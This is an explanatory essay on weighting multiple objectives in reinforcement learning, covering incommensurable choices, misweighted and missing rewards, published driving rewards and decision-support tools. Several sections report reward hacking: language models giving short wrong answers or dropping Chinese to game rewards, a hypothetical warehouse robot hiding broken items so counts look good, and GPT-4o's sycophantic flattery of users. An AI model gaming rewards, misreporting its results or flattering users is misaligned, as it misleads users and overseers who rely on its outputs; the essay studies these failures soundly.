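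With ordinary numbers, even a nonlinear formula can't represent strict priority over all possible combinations of deliveries and breakages. If one could, then at each level of breakages between 0 and 1 it would have to give a higher number to 10 deliveries than to 5, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because any outcome with fewer breakages must get a higher number. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels. But there are more levels than fractions, because the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable and the fractions are countable.

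Strict priority violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Continuity requires that if a person prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r*, some gamble between *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*. Shakerinava and colleagues consider a person who ranks safety above everything else. If *r* is a disaster, any chance of it makes the gamble worse than *q*, and without that chance the gamble is just *p*, which is better than *q*, so no gamble is exactly as good. They cite a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which shows that people who satisfy the other three axioms still rank gambles by expected utility, but the utility may be a list of numbers compared in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may still suffice for a specific task in a known and fixed environment.

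### Weights inferred from a choice and weights stated in advance

The supporting hyperplane result starts from a policy and derives weights that fit it. A designer who trains an agent on a weighted sum chooses the weights first and finds out later which policy they produce. Both can be described with the same numbers, but they require different knowledge. The designer has to judge how many deliveries a breakage is worth, while the manager has to judge whether 80 deliveries with 4 breakages are better than 100 with 12.

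The possible mistakes differ too. If the designer writes *k* = 1 instead of 5, the error makes the robot run A. If the manager picks A from the table, the implied *k* of at most 2.5 is a result of the choice, not its cause. The manager may have misjudged how much breakages matter, but didn't also set a weight wrongly. If B was the right choice, the range of weights it implies automatically contains the right one.

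Thresholds fall between these cases. Somebody has to state the limit in advance, but training can set the weight on it. Ramirez and colleagues describe a common method in which this weight, called a multiplier, usually starts at zero, rises while the model violates the limit and falls while the model is below it. They argue that a limit is easier to state than a weight because it uses the units of the thing it limits, whereas a weight has no meaning on its own. In one of their experiments, they wanted a neural network to use at most half of its parameters. Finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs, and they report that a method that uses the limit directly can solve the same problem in one. These advantages apply to firm requirements, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit softer preferences better.

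A cap can still be wrong, and the tradeoff it implies can help people notice. Suppose the warehouse would give up only five deliveries to avoid a breakage but has capped breakages at three. That cap implies giving up ten deliveries to avoid a breakage, so it is too strict, and raising it to four would bring the tradeoff into the range that fits. The manager can make this correction without knowing exactly how many deliveries avoiding a breakage is worth, as long as they recognize that ten is too many.

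Inferred weights become stated weights when somebody reuses them. Suppose the company takes *k* = 10 from the first warehouse and uses it to train robots for a second one, where avoiding a breakage means making 12 fewer deliveries. The new robots will not take the extra care, and may break more than three items per shift. Ramirez and colleagues warn that penalties rarely transfer between problems, because a penalty's effect depends on the scale of the objectives and how they respond to training.

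### When no weights are correct

So far, the manager has either preferred one policy to another or found them equally good, but some choices may fit neither case. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang discusses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to care for his mother. The student had a good idea of what each choice would achieve, but he found neither better. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Such choices violate completeness, the axiom that any two options are either ranked or equal.

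Philosophers use the small improvement test to tell incommensurable options from equal ones. If the student's two options were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. But he would probably still be torn if he could contribute slightly more to the war effort, so the options were not equal.

A weighted sum can't represent a lack of preference that persists after one option improves slightly. Suppose the robot handles family heirlooms, and the manager has no preference between B and C because they seem incommensurable. A designer might represent this with *k* = 10, which gives both policies 40 points. If B then improves from 80 to 81 deliveries, it scores 41 and ranks above C, but the manager would still be undecided.

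Wang argues that AI agents that work by optimizing cannot recognize a hard choice, and calls this the identification problem. A single scoring formula always ranks one option above the other or scores them equally. Finding the Pareto front doesn't help, because the front alone doesn't show whether two options on it are ranked, equal or incommensurable. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on a Pareto front, although nobody would find that choice hard. A shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and those options could both be on a front too.

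The organ allocation example in Wang's paper shows how a hard choice can go unnoticed inside a system. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donor livers in the United States. One rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once somebody sets the penalty, the rule produces a complete ranking and no individual decision looks hard. But setting the penalty means trading total deaths against fairness between regions. The researchers plotted these trade-offs and left the decision to policymakers.

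Hard choices also make it risky to infer weights from behaviour. Wang imagines a traveller who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon all along, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after some thought. An observer sees the same choice in each case. If the manager of the heirloom warehouse picks C arbitrarily, software that infers a *k* of at least 10 has learned a preference the manager doesn't have.

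Wang's argument is most convincing for agents with a fixed scoring formula and less convincing for language models, which can describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that such models only imitate a decision-maker by predicting text, and that their designers settled the trade-offs during training. But a model that reliably warned people about hard choices would be useful even if it made no choice itself. Wang accepts that training could produce this ability in theory, but doubts that developers could collect suitable data, because few people can reliably tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. The argument also doesn't rule out other designs, and Wang suggests one in which several slightly different scoring formulas have to agree.

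If some options are incommensurable, the objection about reward misspecification needs adjusting. Wang argues that even experts who agreed completely about values might conclude that no single set of precise weights is correct. If so, a designer can't be wrong by missing the true set, though some weights may still be clearly wrong. Wang draws on a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either. Suppose that any *k* from 4 to 15 is permissible for the heirlooms. Then B and C are both acceptable, and B would need 95 deliveries to be at least as good as C at every permissible rate. A is still a mistake, because it comes first only when *k* is at most 2.5.

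### Is a hard choice only an uncertain one?

Some philosophers hold that hard choices are hard only because people lack knowledge. Wang calls this view epistemicism, cites Paul Forrester's *Epistemicism and Commensurability* (2022) as an example, and describes it as a minority position. On this view there is a correct exchange rate for the heirlooms, but the manager doesn't know it.

Epistemicism can explain the result of the small improvement test. Suppose the manager believes that the correct *k* is somewhere between 4 and 15. B is better than C if *k* is below 10, and worse if *k* is above 10. One more delivery under B moves that boundary from 10 to about 10.3, which hardly reduces the manager's doubt. The manager therefore remains undecided, just as someone facing incommensurable options would. The test shows that the manager doesn't regard B and C as exactly equal, but one of them may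 still be better.

Wang answers that the student's choice would have been hard even if he could have predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. An epistemicist can reply that the student would still be uncertain about how much each consequence matters. Wang rejects epistemicism but does not argue against it in the paper. Records of what people choose are unlikely to settle the disagreement, since people would hesitate over the same pairs of options under either view.

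If hard choices are uncertain, a manager who picks B over C may be making a mistake that nobody can detect yet, and further investigation could in principle reveal the correct weights. If the options are incommensurable, the manager is not making that kind of mistake, and a system that reports one option as optimal misleads its users. In either case, a designer who writes *k* = 10 into the robot's reward states the exchange rate more precisely than anyone can justify.

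## How much harm comes from wrong weights, and how much from wrong or missing objectives

A warehouse that scores its robot only on deliveries could add breakages as a second objective. The score would then count breakages, but might give them the wrong weight. Critics who hold the strong version of the objection must claim that this is no improvement, because a wrong weight does as much harm as a missing objective.

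### Nine faulty rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues made an early systematic comparison using four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they wrote a true reward, representing what the designers want, and one or more faulty versions of it. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on the faulty versions and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

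| Task | Fault in the reward | Kind of fault | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Wrong quantity | Yes |
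| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Wrong quantity | Yes |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost of treatment | Wrong quantity | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong quantity | No |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Too narrow an area | Yes |

One of the four misweightings did harm, compared with four of the five other faults. Some of the failures were abrupt. When the reward used average speed in place of commute time, small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This raised average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

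Nine cases are too few to settle the matter. If the five failures had fallen on the nine rewards at random, at most one would have hit a misweighted reward about one time in six. The table also covers only what happened as networks grew. When Pan and colleagues instead trained an agent for longer on the misweighted Riverraid reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell. If that case counts as a failure, two of the four misweighted rewards failed, compared with four of the five others, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about two times in five.

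The tally also depends on how the cases are sorted. Leaving out the political cost of restrictions is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so that case could count as an extreme misweighting. Counting it that way and using the longer Riverraid run changes the tally to three of five against three of four. Pan and colleagues also chose how far to shift each weight, and a larger shift might have done more harm.

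In a second part of the paper, however, misweighted rewards often produced policies that the researchers considered bad. To test methods of detecting bad policies, one of the authors labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. 16 of the 22 policies trained on misweighted traffic rewards were problematic, compared with 22 of the 52 trained on rewards with other faults. These shares can't be used to rank the faults by harm, because the collection of labelled policies leaves out ambiguous ones.

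Pan and colleagues expected the problem to grow as agents became more capable. Newer evidence on model size is more mixed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models exploited faulty rewards less when answering safety questions about images, but the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still did so at a rate of 11.9 percent under an improved reward.

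### What a missing objective can cost

A nonzero weight limits the damage even when it is badly wrong. Suppose the true exchange rate in the warehouse is five deliveries per breakage, and engineers find a policy G that makes 101 deliveries but breaks 60 items. A designer who wrongly sets *k* to 1 still rejects G, because it scores 41 and A scores 88. The robot runs A, whose true score is 20 points per shift below B's. A designer who leaves breakages out of the reward gets G, because it makes the most deliveries. Its true score is 101 − 300 = −199, 259 points below B's.

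This is because a robot with exchange rate *k* accepts at most 1/*k* extra breakages for each extra delivery. G makes 21 more deliveries than B, so at *k* = 1, a policy that makes as many deliveries as G can beat B only if it breaks at most 21 more items than B. At *k* = 0.01, the limit is 2,100. If breakages have no weight, there is no limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a general version of this problem. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the agent's objective mentions only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but a constraint, such as limited money or attention, prevents all of them from rising together. They first prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum there:

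1. Suppose an unlisted attribute is still above its minimum.
2. Lowering it slightly frees some of the limited resource.
3. The agent can use that resource to raise a listed attribute, which improves its score.
4. So the agent had not yet reached its best state.

Their main theorem is that the agent eventually pushes people's utility below any given level if the minimum of some unlisted attribute is low enough and one further condition holds. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that utility is compact. This means roughly that the set includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity, so any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. The theorem also holds in reverse, so when the condition fails, some incomplete objective exists that doesn't guarantee such losses.

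They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. In their simulation, the system maximizes only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, then falls below its starting level.

The same set-up allows a direct comparison with wrong weights. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best states under four different objectives are as follows.

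| What the system maximizes | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally weighted | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| All four, revenue weighted 4 times as much | 9.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 16.1 |
| Revenue and engagement only | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| All four, revenue weighted 10 times as much | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.8 |

Overweighting revenue by a factor of four does less harm than leaving out two attributes, but overweighting it by a factor of ten does more. Omission does fairly little harm here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. If they could fall much further, and each drop freed resources for revenue, the result in the third row would be far worse.

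Wrong weights can still do great harm when the list of objectives is complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a form of diminishing returns that is enough to meet their condition. With such returns, an agent with wrong but positive weights always stops at some finite loss, though a small enough weight can make that loss arbitrarily large. Without diminishing returns, the loss may have no limit. Suppose the robot could always gain another delivery by breaking 0.3 more items. At *k* = 1, each extra delivery would add 0.7 points to the robot's score, so the robot would never stop, but at the true rate of 5 each one would lose half a point.

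The theorem assumes that attributes compete for a resource and that the agent optimizes without end. But an unlisted objective may improve along with a listed one. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid example with the shooting penalty, the reward left out the game score. Larger networks still raised the score because they kept the plane alive longer and so passed more checkpoints.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to stop the agent from changing any unlisted attribute, which they concede is difficult when nobody knows what all of those attributes are. The second is to let people replace the objective at regular intervals. Each time, they list the attributes that currently matter most per unit of the limited resource, and the new objective must value these against one another exactly as people do. If the agent also wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too much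 between revisions, utility is guaranteed to rise. The second remedy therefore still requires the right trade-offs among the listed attributes, but people only have to know that the unlisted ones currently matter less per unit of the resource.

Keeping scores separate doesn't reveal a missing objective. If G also blocked the fire exits, a manager choosing from a table of deliveries and breakages would not know unless someone had thought to add a column for fire exits. But that column would be useful even before anyone had decided how many deliveries a clear fire exit is worth.

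### Exchange rates in published driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how large designers' mistakes with weights can be. It reviews 19 papers on training self-driving cars and examines ten of their rewards in detail. For nine of the ten, Knox and colleagues could estimate the total reward of three drives: one where the car stays parked, one where it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one where it reaches its destination. Seven of the nine rewards score the crash higher than staying parked, though people would presumably prefer the parked car.

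One of these seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. That reward gives one point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for complete collision damage, so the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues estimate 501 points for a drive that ends in a crash halfway, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving. The crash lowers the total mostly because the car misses the reward for the second half of the route.

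Six of the seven rewards penalize crashes in some way, and the seventh is for a racing game. In those six, the penalty is weighted too low to outweigh the reward for driving. This is strong evidence that giving an objective the wrong weight can be nearly as bad as leaving it out.

For the two rewards that rank the parked car above the crash, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk they allow. The stricter one is for a car that travels 40 metres through a crowd. Staying parked until time runs out scores −120, arriving scores −31.42, and crashing halfway scores about −2,342. If *p* is the chance of arriving safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

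−120 = *p* × (−31.42) + (1 − *p*) × (−2,342)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.962. That is about 25 successful trips for each crash, or one crash per 1.02 kilometres. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but its final figures match the −2,342 that follows from the stated reward.) The other reward allows a crash every 0.11 kilometres. By the paper's rough estimate, even the stricter reward tolerates about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 have in the United States.

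That comparison is loose, because the car in the crowd moves at walking pace and the figures for teenagers come from crashes reported to the police. The calculations also don't show that cars trained on these rewards would crash often. Arriving safely scores highest under all nine rewards, so an agent that can drive without risk has an incentive to do so. The weight on crashes matters when the agent cannot avoid some risk, and a cautious person might then decide not to drive at all.

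A small crash penalty can also have a practical purpose, because an agent that can't yet drive may learn from a large one that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight on crashes and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until training gave satisfactory results. Weights chosen this way may reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn and be a poor measure of how much people mind a crash.

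Many of the rewards also had faults that changing the weights would not fix. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded following rules of thumb, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, which can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Progress is also hard to measure. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest, but most passengers would prefer the second.

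Checking exchange rates in this way requires only a few imagined outcomes and some arithmetic, with no training. Knox and colleagues note that much of their method also applies to the weights people choose after multi-objective learning. In the warehouse, the formula "deliveries minus breakages" implies that one extra delivery makes up for one broken item, and a manager could reject that exchange rate before the robot makes its first trip.

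### Language models trained on several rewards

Experiments by Li and colleagues on multi-reward hacking showed that adding up valid rewards can badly damage a language model. Other recent experiments show that the harm depends on more than the weights. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematics problems, with separate rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. The researchers combined these rewards in several ways and tested the resulting models on three sets of competition problems. All scores are averages out of 100.

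| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy counted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Weights adjusted during training | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

With equal weights, the model became much worse at mathematics and learned to give short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

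The weights alone don't explain this. With equal weights, a correct answer with the right format and length earns three points and an otherwise identical wrong one earns two, so the reward still favours getting the answer right. The model trained with double weight on accuracy did better on all three measures. If a policy maximizes a sum with positive weights, no other policy can beat it on every measure, so training with equal weights evidently failed to maximize the equally weighted sum.

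Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to the order in which the model learns. Format and length are easier to learn than mathematics, so the model improves on them first. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Once nearly all of the model's answers are short and wrong, few groups contain a correct answer to strengthen. The method Yuan and colleagues propose raises the weight of any reward that is low, unstable or no longer improving. It restored accuracy but did somewhat worse on format and length.

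Liu and colleagues found another weakness in GRPO. The algorithm rescales the reward differences within each group of answers, so if a group has only two answers and one earns no reward, the other is reinforced equally whether it earned one reward or both.

The harm from equal weights varied between experiments. When Yuan and colleagues kept the equal weights but changed the training algorithm, accuracy was 52.5 or 54.3, only slightly below the untrained model. A different model improved from 8.5 to 15.9 with equal weights under GRPO. A third test rewarded helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly rose together. The overall score was 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with adjusted weights. The small difference fits the premise that the combination step matters only when objectives conflict.

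An experiment on translation comes closest to separating a fault in an objective from a fault in the combination. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward was faulty because the model could raise it by not writing Chinese at all. The combination was also faulty because the two rewards varied by different amounts, and Ichihara and colleagues prove that under GRPO, the reward that varies more has more influence on training. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards are weighted equally but have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.2 and 0.98.

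The researchers corrected each flaw separately and then both together. They corrected the objective by adding a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, and the combination by rescaling the rewards before summing them. The table gives the share of output that was not in Chinese.

| Training | Original readability score | Score with a penalty for other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% |
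| Plain sum | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| Rescaled sum | 5.6% | 0.6% |

Either correction alone prevented most of the failure. Another language model judged the trained model's translations against the untrained model's. It preferred the trained model's 33 percent of the time with neither correction, about 72 percent with either one, and 74 percent with both. The severe failure therefore required both flaws and can't be attributed to just one. Correcting the objective did more to keep the output in Chinese, but it worked because the researchers already knew what the model was doing wrong, which rescaling did not require.

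Rescaling gives every reward a similar influence, whether or not the designers consider them equally important. Ichihara and colleagues warn that this could be a problem when one reward concerns safety and another style. Yuan and colleagues say that adjusting weights does not check whether the rewards themselves are valid. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the loss of information as a general problem. They say that when developers compress many human concerns into one score, good and bad behaviour can receive the same score, and the model may learn whichever is easier to produce.

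### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. A change in the mix of rewards contributed to the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

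OpenAI trains its models on many rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

This resembles a misweighting, because adding a reward reduces the relative influence of the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. In the warehouse example, a speed bonus of one point per delivery would turn "deliveries minus five times breakages" into "twice the deliveries minus five times breakages", so each breakage would cancel out 2.5 deliveries instead of five. But the new reward was itself imperfect, since users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI's explanation is tentative,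 and the company published neither the weights nor an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each fault contributed.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and completed the release on Friday, April 25. It responded to the problem on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

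Restoring the old version was fast because OpenAI still had it and could switch users back without retraining. The company also decided to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when other measurements look good. These changes give a name and a score to something the release tests had left out, rather than setting a better weight for user ratings.

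## Reply one: let people choose after the agent has learned

One reply to the objection is that someone still has to settle the trade-off, but they can do it later and with more information. The agent first learns a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs. People then see what each policy achieves and pick one. In the warehouse, the manager chooses from the table of deliveries and breakages, and nobody has to decide in advance how many deliveries a breakage is worth.

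Roijers and colleagues call this the "decision support scenario". It suits problems in which nobody can state the weights, or even the right kind of formula, at any stage. For example, the decision may belong to a committee or legislature whose members have different priorities. The algorithm removes only the policies that no acceptable formula would select, and the users choose from the rest.

The Pareto front doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so engineers can compute it before they know who will choose. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) describes a single neural network that learns the policies on the front together, without a separate round of training for each trade-off. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) describes a tool for policymakers weighing the spread of a disease against economic costs. At each decision point, the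 tool computes the best policy for each of a representative set of weights, simulates the results and shows the range of likely costs. A list built this way contains only policies that some weighted sum ranks first, so in the warehouse it would omit E.

### The case for choosing afterwards

Roijers and colleagues accept that designers could usually find a way to fix the weights in advance. In their example of a train line that blocks a beautiful view, economists could measure how far house prices fall in the neighbourhoods that lose it. But this forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which Roijers and colleagues consider much harder than choosing among real alternatives. They point out that decision analysts normally present the alternatives first and ask about preferences afterwards, but they don't report an experiment that compares the two orders.

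Hayes and colleagues argue against tuning a single reward by trial and error. Their first objection is that engineers try a few formulas and stop when the behaviour is acceptable, which may be far from the best available. Suppose a designer starts with *k* = 1, dislikes the 12 breakages, jumps to *k* = 20 and gets C. One breakage per shift looks fine, so the designer stops and never learns about B, which may suit the warehouse better.

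It is also hard to predict results from the numbers in a reward. Hayes and colleagues note that doubling the reward for electricity need not double a power station's output. The warehouse robot responds to some changes in *k* but not to others. Engineers who set such numbers are guessing both what the agent will do and what the real decision-makers, such as the government that owns a reservoir, want. Hayes and colleagues object that this puts power "where it does not belong: with the engineers".

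Separate scores can also help people find out why an agent behaved badly. In an example by Hayes and colleagues, a household robot has smashed a vase, and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. An agent with a single score can only report that swerving would have lowered the expected value by 3.451. An agent with separate scores might report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 percent. The owner may think the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, which is a mistake in predicting outcomes. Or the owner may accept the estimate but think a gentle bump would hardly have bothered the dog, which is a mistake in the trade-off. These mistakes need different fixes, and the owner couldn't tell from the single number which one the robot had made.

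Hayes and colleagues add that people change their minds, which is the subject of a later reply.

Some of these advantages don't require a set of policies. An engineer who trains a robot on "deliveries minus breakages" can still record the two numbers separately and show them to the manager. The manager would then see the 12 breakages under A, but not that a policy with 80 deliveries and 4 breakages was available, which they need to know to judge whether 12 is too many.

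### Two studies of a clutch

As evidence from practice, Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a part that connects and disconnects loads in heavy machinery. The clutch should engage quickly, but if its piston moves too fast, the machine jolts. Van Vaerenbergh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2012) trained a controller in simulation, then continued training it on a real clutch. According to Hayes and colleagues, its scalar reward covered speed and smoothness implicitly, and the results were acceptable.

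An earlier paper from the same project shows how a single reward can hide a trade-off. Gagliolo, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, in *Policy search reinforcement learning for automatic wet clutch engagement*, scored each simulated attempt by

*R* = γᵗ × *c* / (*v* + *c*)

where *t* is the time taken to engage, *v* is the speed of the piston when it reaches the plates, *c* is a constant of 0.001 and γ is the discount factor, which here also sets the exchange rate between speed and smoothness. With γ = 0.5, each extra second halves the score, so an engagement at *v* = 0.001 ties with one that takes a second longer and has a piston speed of zero. With γ = 0.9, the slower engagement only has to reduce *v* to 0.0008 to tie. The team tried higher values of γ in preliminary tests and then settled on 0.5 as a good compromise. Someone who read only the reward formula would have to do this arithmetic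 to find out what the compromise was.

The second study, *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods* (Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues, 2013), applied several formulas for combining the objectives to the clutch and compared the approximate Pareto fronts they produced. It also used a simple search algorithm to vary each formula's settings. Hayes and colleagues report that some of the resulting policies were better than those in the original study.

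That result supports the complaint about half-blind search. It is weaker evidence for letting people choose, because the improvement came from trying more formulas. An engineer might have found the same policies by testing many single rewards. Neither study tested whether the people who use clutches choose well from a list.

### Choosing among 75 traffic plans

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, studied the people who make the choice. They worked with the city of Amsterdam on traffic control in one of its busiest areas. The plans had 11 objectives, covering delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of traffic. The team simulated two hours of rush hour under 256 settings, ten times each, and removed the dominated ones, which left 75, too many to compare at a glance.

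Their software therefore asks the user questions. It estimates how much the user would like each option and how uncertain that estimate is, and uses both to decide which option to show next. In the pairwise format, the user compares the best option so far with a new one. In the ranking format, the user places each new option in a growing ordered list. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid asking for numerical scores because people find these unnatural and give different ones depending on their mood. They show only achievable options so that users don't form unrealistic expectations.

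Two traffic experts from the city used both formats, and each stopped when satisfied. They answered 22 and 20 questions in the pairwise format and 8 and 12 in the ranking format. No session took much longer than six minutes. Both experts found the tool useful and preferred ranking. They arrived at the same plan with ranking but at different plans with pairwise comparison.

At least one expert must have chosen different plans in the two formats, because the two experts disagreed only in the pairwise format. The wording of the questions may not be the cause, since the software also selects which options to show, and the experts saw fewer than a third of the 75 options in each session. Either way, the final plan depended on how the software ran the session. The study had only two experts and no independent record of what they wanted, so it can't show which plan was better.

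A larger test used 50 people recruited online, who chose among 50 job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. Each person received a description of someone's preferences and had one minute per format to find that person a good job. The formats led to offers of similar quality, although ranking had done better in computer simulations. Participants most often felt that the software understood them when they used pairwise comparison, but most would have preferred to use ranking. Because they were applying preferences the researchers had written, the test doesn't measure how well people work out their own.

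The software also assumes, before the user answers any questions, that they care equally about every objective. It drops this assumption after the first few questions. In simulations, the assumption helped at first but led to worse choices if the software kept it. The effect of equal weights depends on how someone divided up the objectives. If a city recorded car delays separately for four directions but had only one figure for cyclists, cars would start with four times the weight of bicycles.

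### Learning the trade-off from comparisons

People also make mistakes when they compare options. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, allow for this by treating the weights as uncertain and updating their probabilities after each answer. Suppose software for the warehouse initially considers every *k* between 0 and 20 equally likely, and assumes that the manager gives the right answer nine times out of ten. The manager prefers B to C and then B to A. Multiplying the starting probabilities by the chance of each answer gives

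*k* below 2.5: 0.125 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.011

*k* from 2.5 to 10: 0.375 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.304

*k* above 10: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045

Dividing each number by their total gives an 84 percent probability that B is the best policy, 12.5 percent for C and 3 percent for A. A manager who answered the first question wrongly can still end up with C after a few more questions.

The manager never has to name an exchange rate, so people have less to specify. But somebody still chose the range of 0 to 20, the error rate and the weighted sum. Zintgraf and colleagues allow for a much wider range of formulas, but they also assume that the user has a fixed utility function and that inconsistent answers are random errors. If two options are incommensurable in Wang's sense, the manager's answers may vary because the manager has no settled preference, and the software will still select one policy as best.

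Methods also differ in what people compare. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) has users compare whole policies, and looks for the best policy for one user instead of the whole front. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) have a teacher compare short stretches of behaviour under a given list of weights. For example, the teacher might say which of two drives is better if safety counts for 70 percent and speed for 30. The method uses these answers to learn a separate reward for each objective, then trains an agent that can follow any weights.

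Mu and colleagues report that their method performed about as well as one that knew the true rewards, and better in simulated energy management and highway driving. The method helps designers who can recognize safe driving but can't write a formula for it, though it doesn't help them decide how much safety should count, because the weights are part of every question.

### What the list leaves out or gets wrong

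A choice from a list can still be wrong. Seeing the outcomes first makes a mistake less likely, but if B is the right policy and the manager picks A, the warehouse loses as much as if a designer had written *k* = 1.

The manager may also choose well from a list whose figures are wrong. Suppose that during training the robot learns to push broken items behind the shelves, where nobody counts them. Under this policy, H, it makes 95 deliveries and breaks 14 items per shift, but the table shows only one breakage. By the recorded figures, H dominates B, C and E, so the algorithm deletes all three before the manager sees them. Only A and H remain, and a manager who would give up even half a delivery to avoid a breakage will pick H. If avoiding a breakage is really worth five deliveries, H is worth 25 points, compared with 60 for B.

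Removing dominated policies usually saves the manager effort without losing anything useful, but here it removes the good options. Waiting until after training to choose doesn't help, because the fault is in how the warehouse counts breakages. Separate scores do let the manager check a figure such as one breakage per shift against the stock records. A safer list would also keep some policies that an implausibly good one dominates.

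The numbers can be wrong even when nothing is hidden. Gagliolo and colleagues wanted to reduce jolting, but their simulation ended when the piston touched the plates, before any jolt occurred. They used the piston's speed at contact as a substitute and planned to measure the jolt on the real machine.

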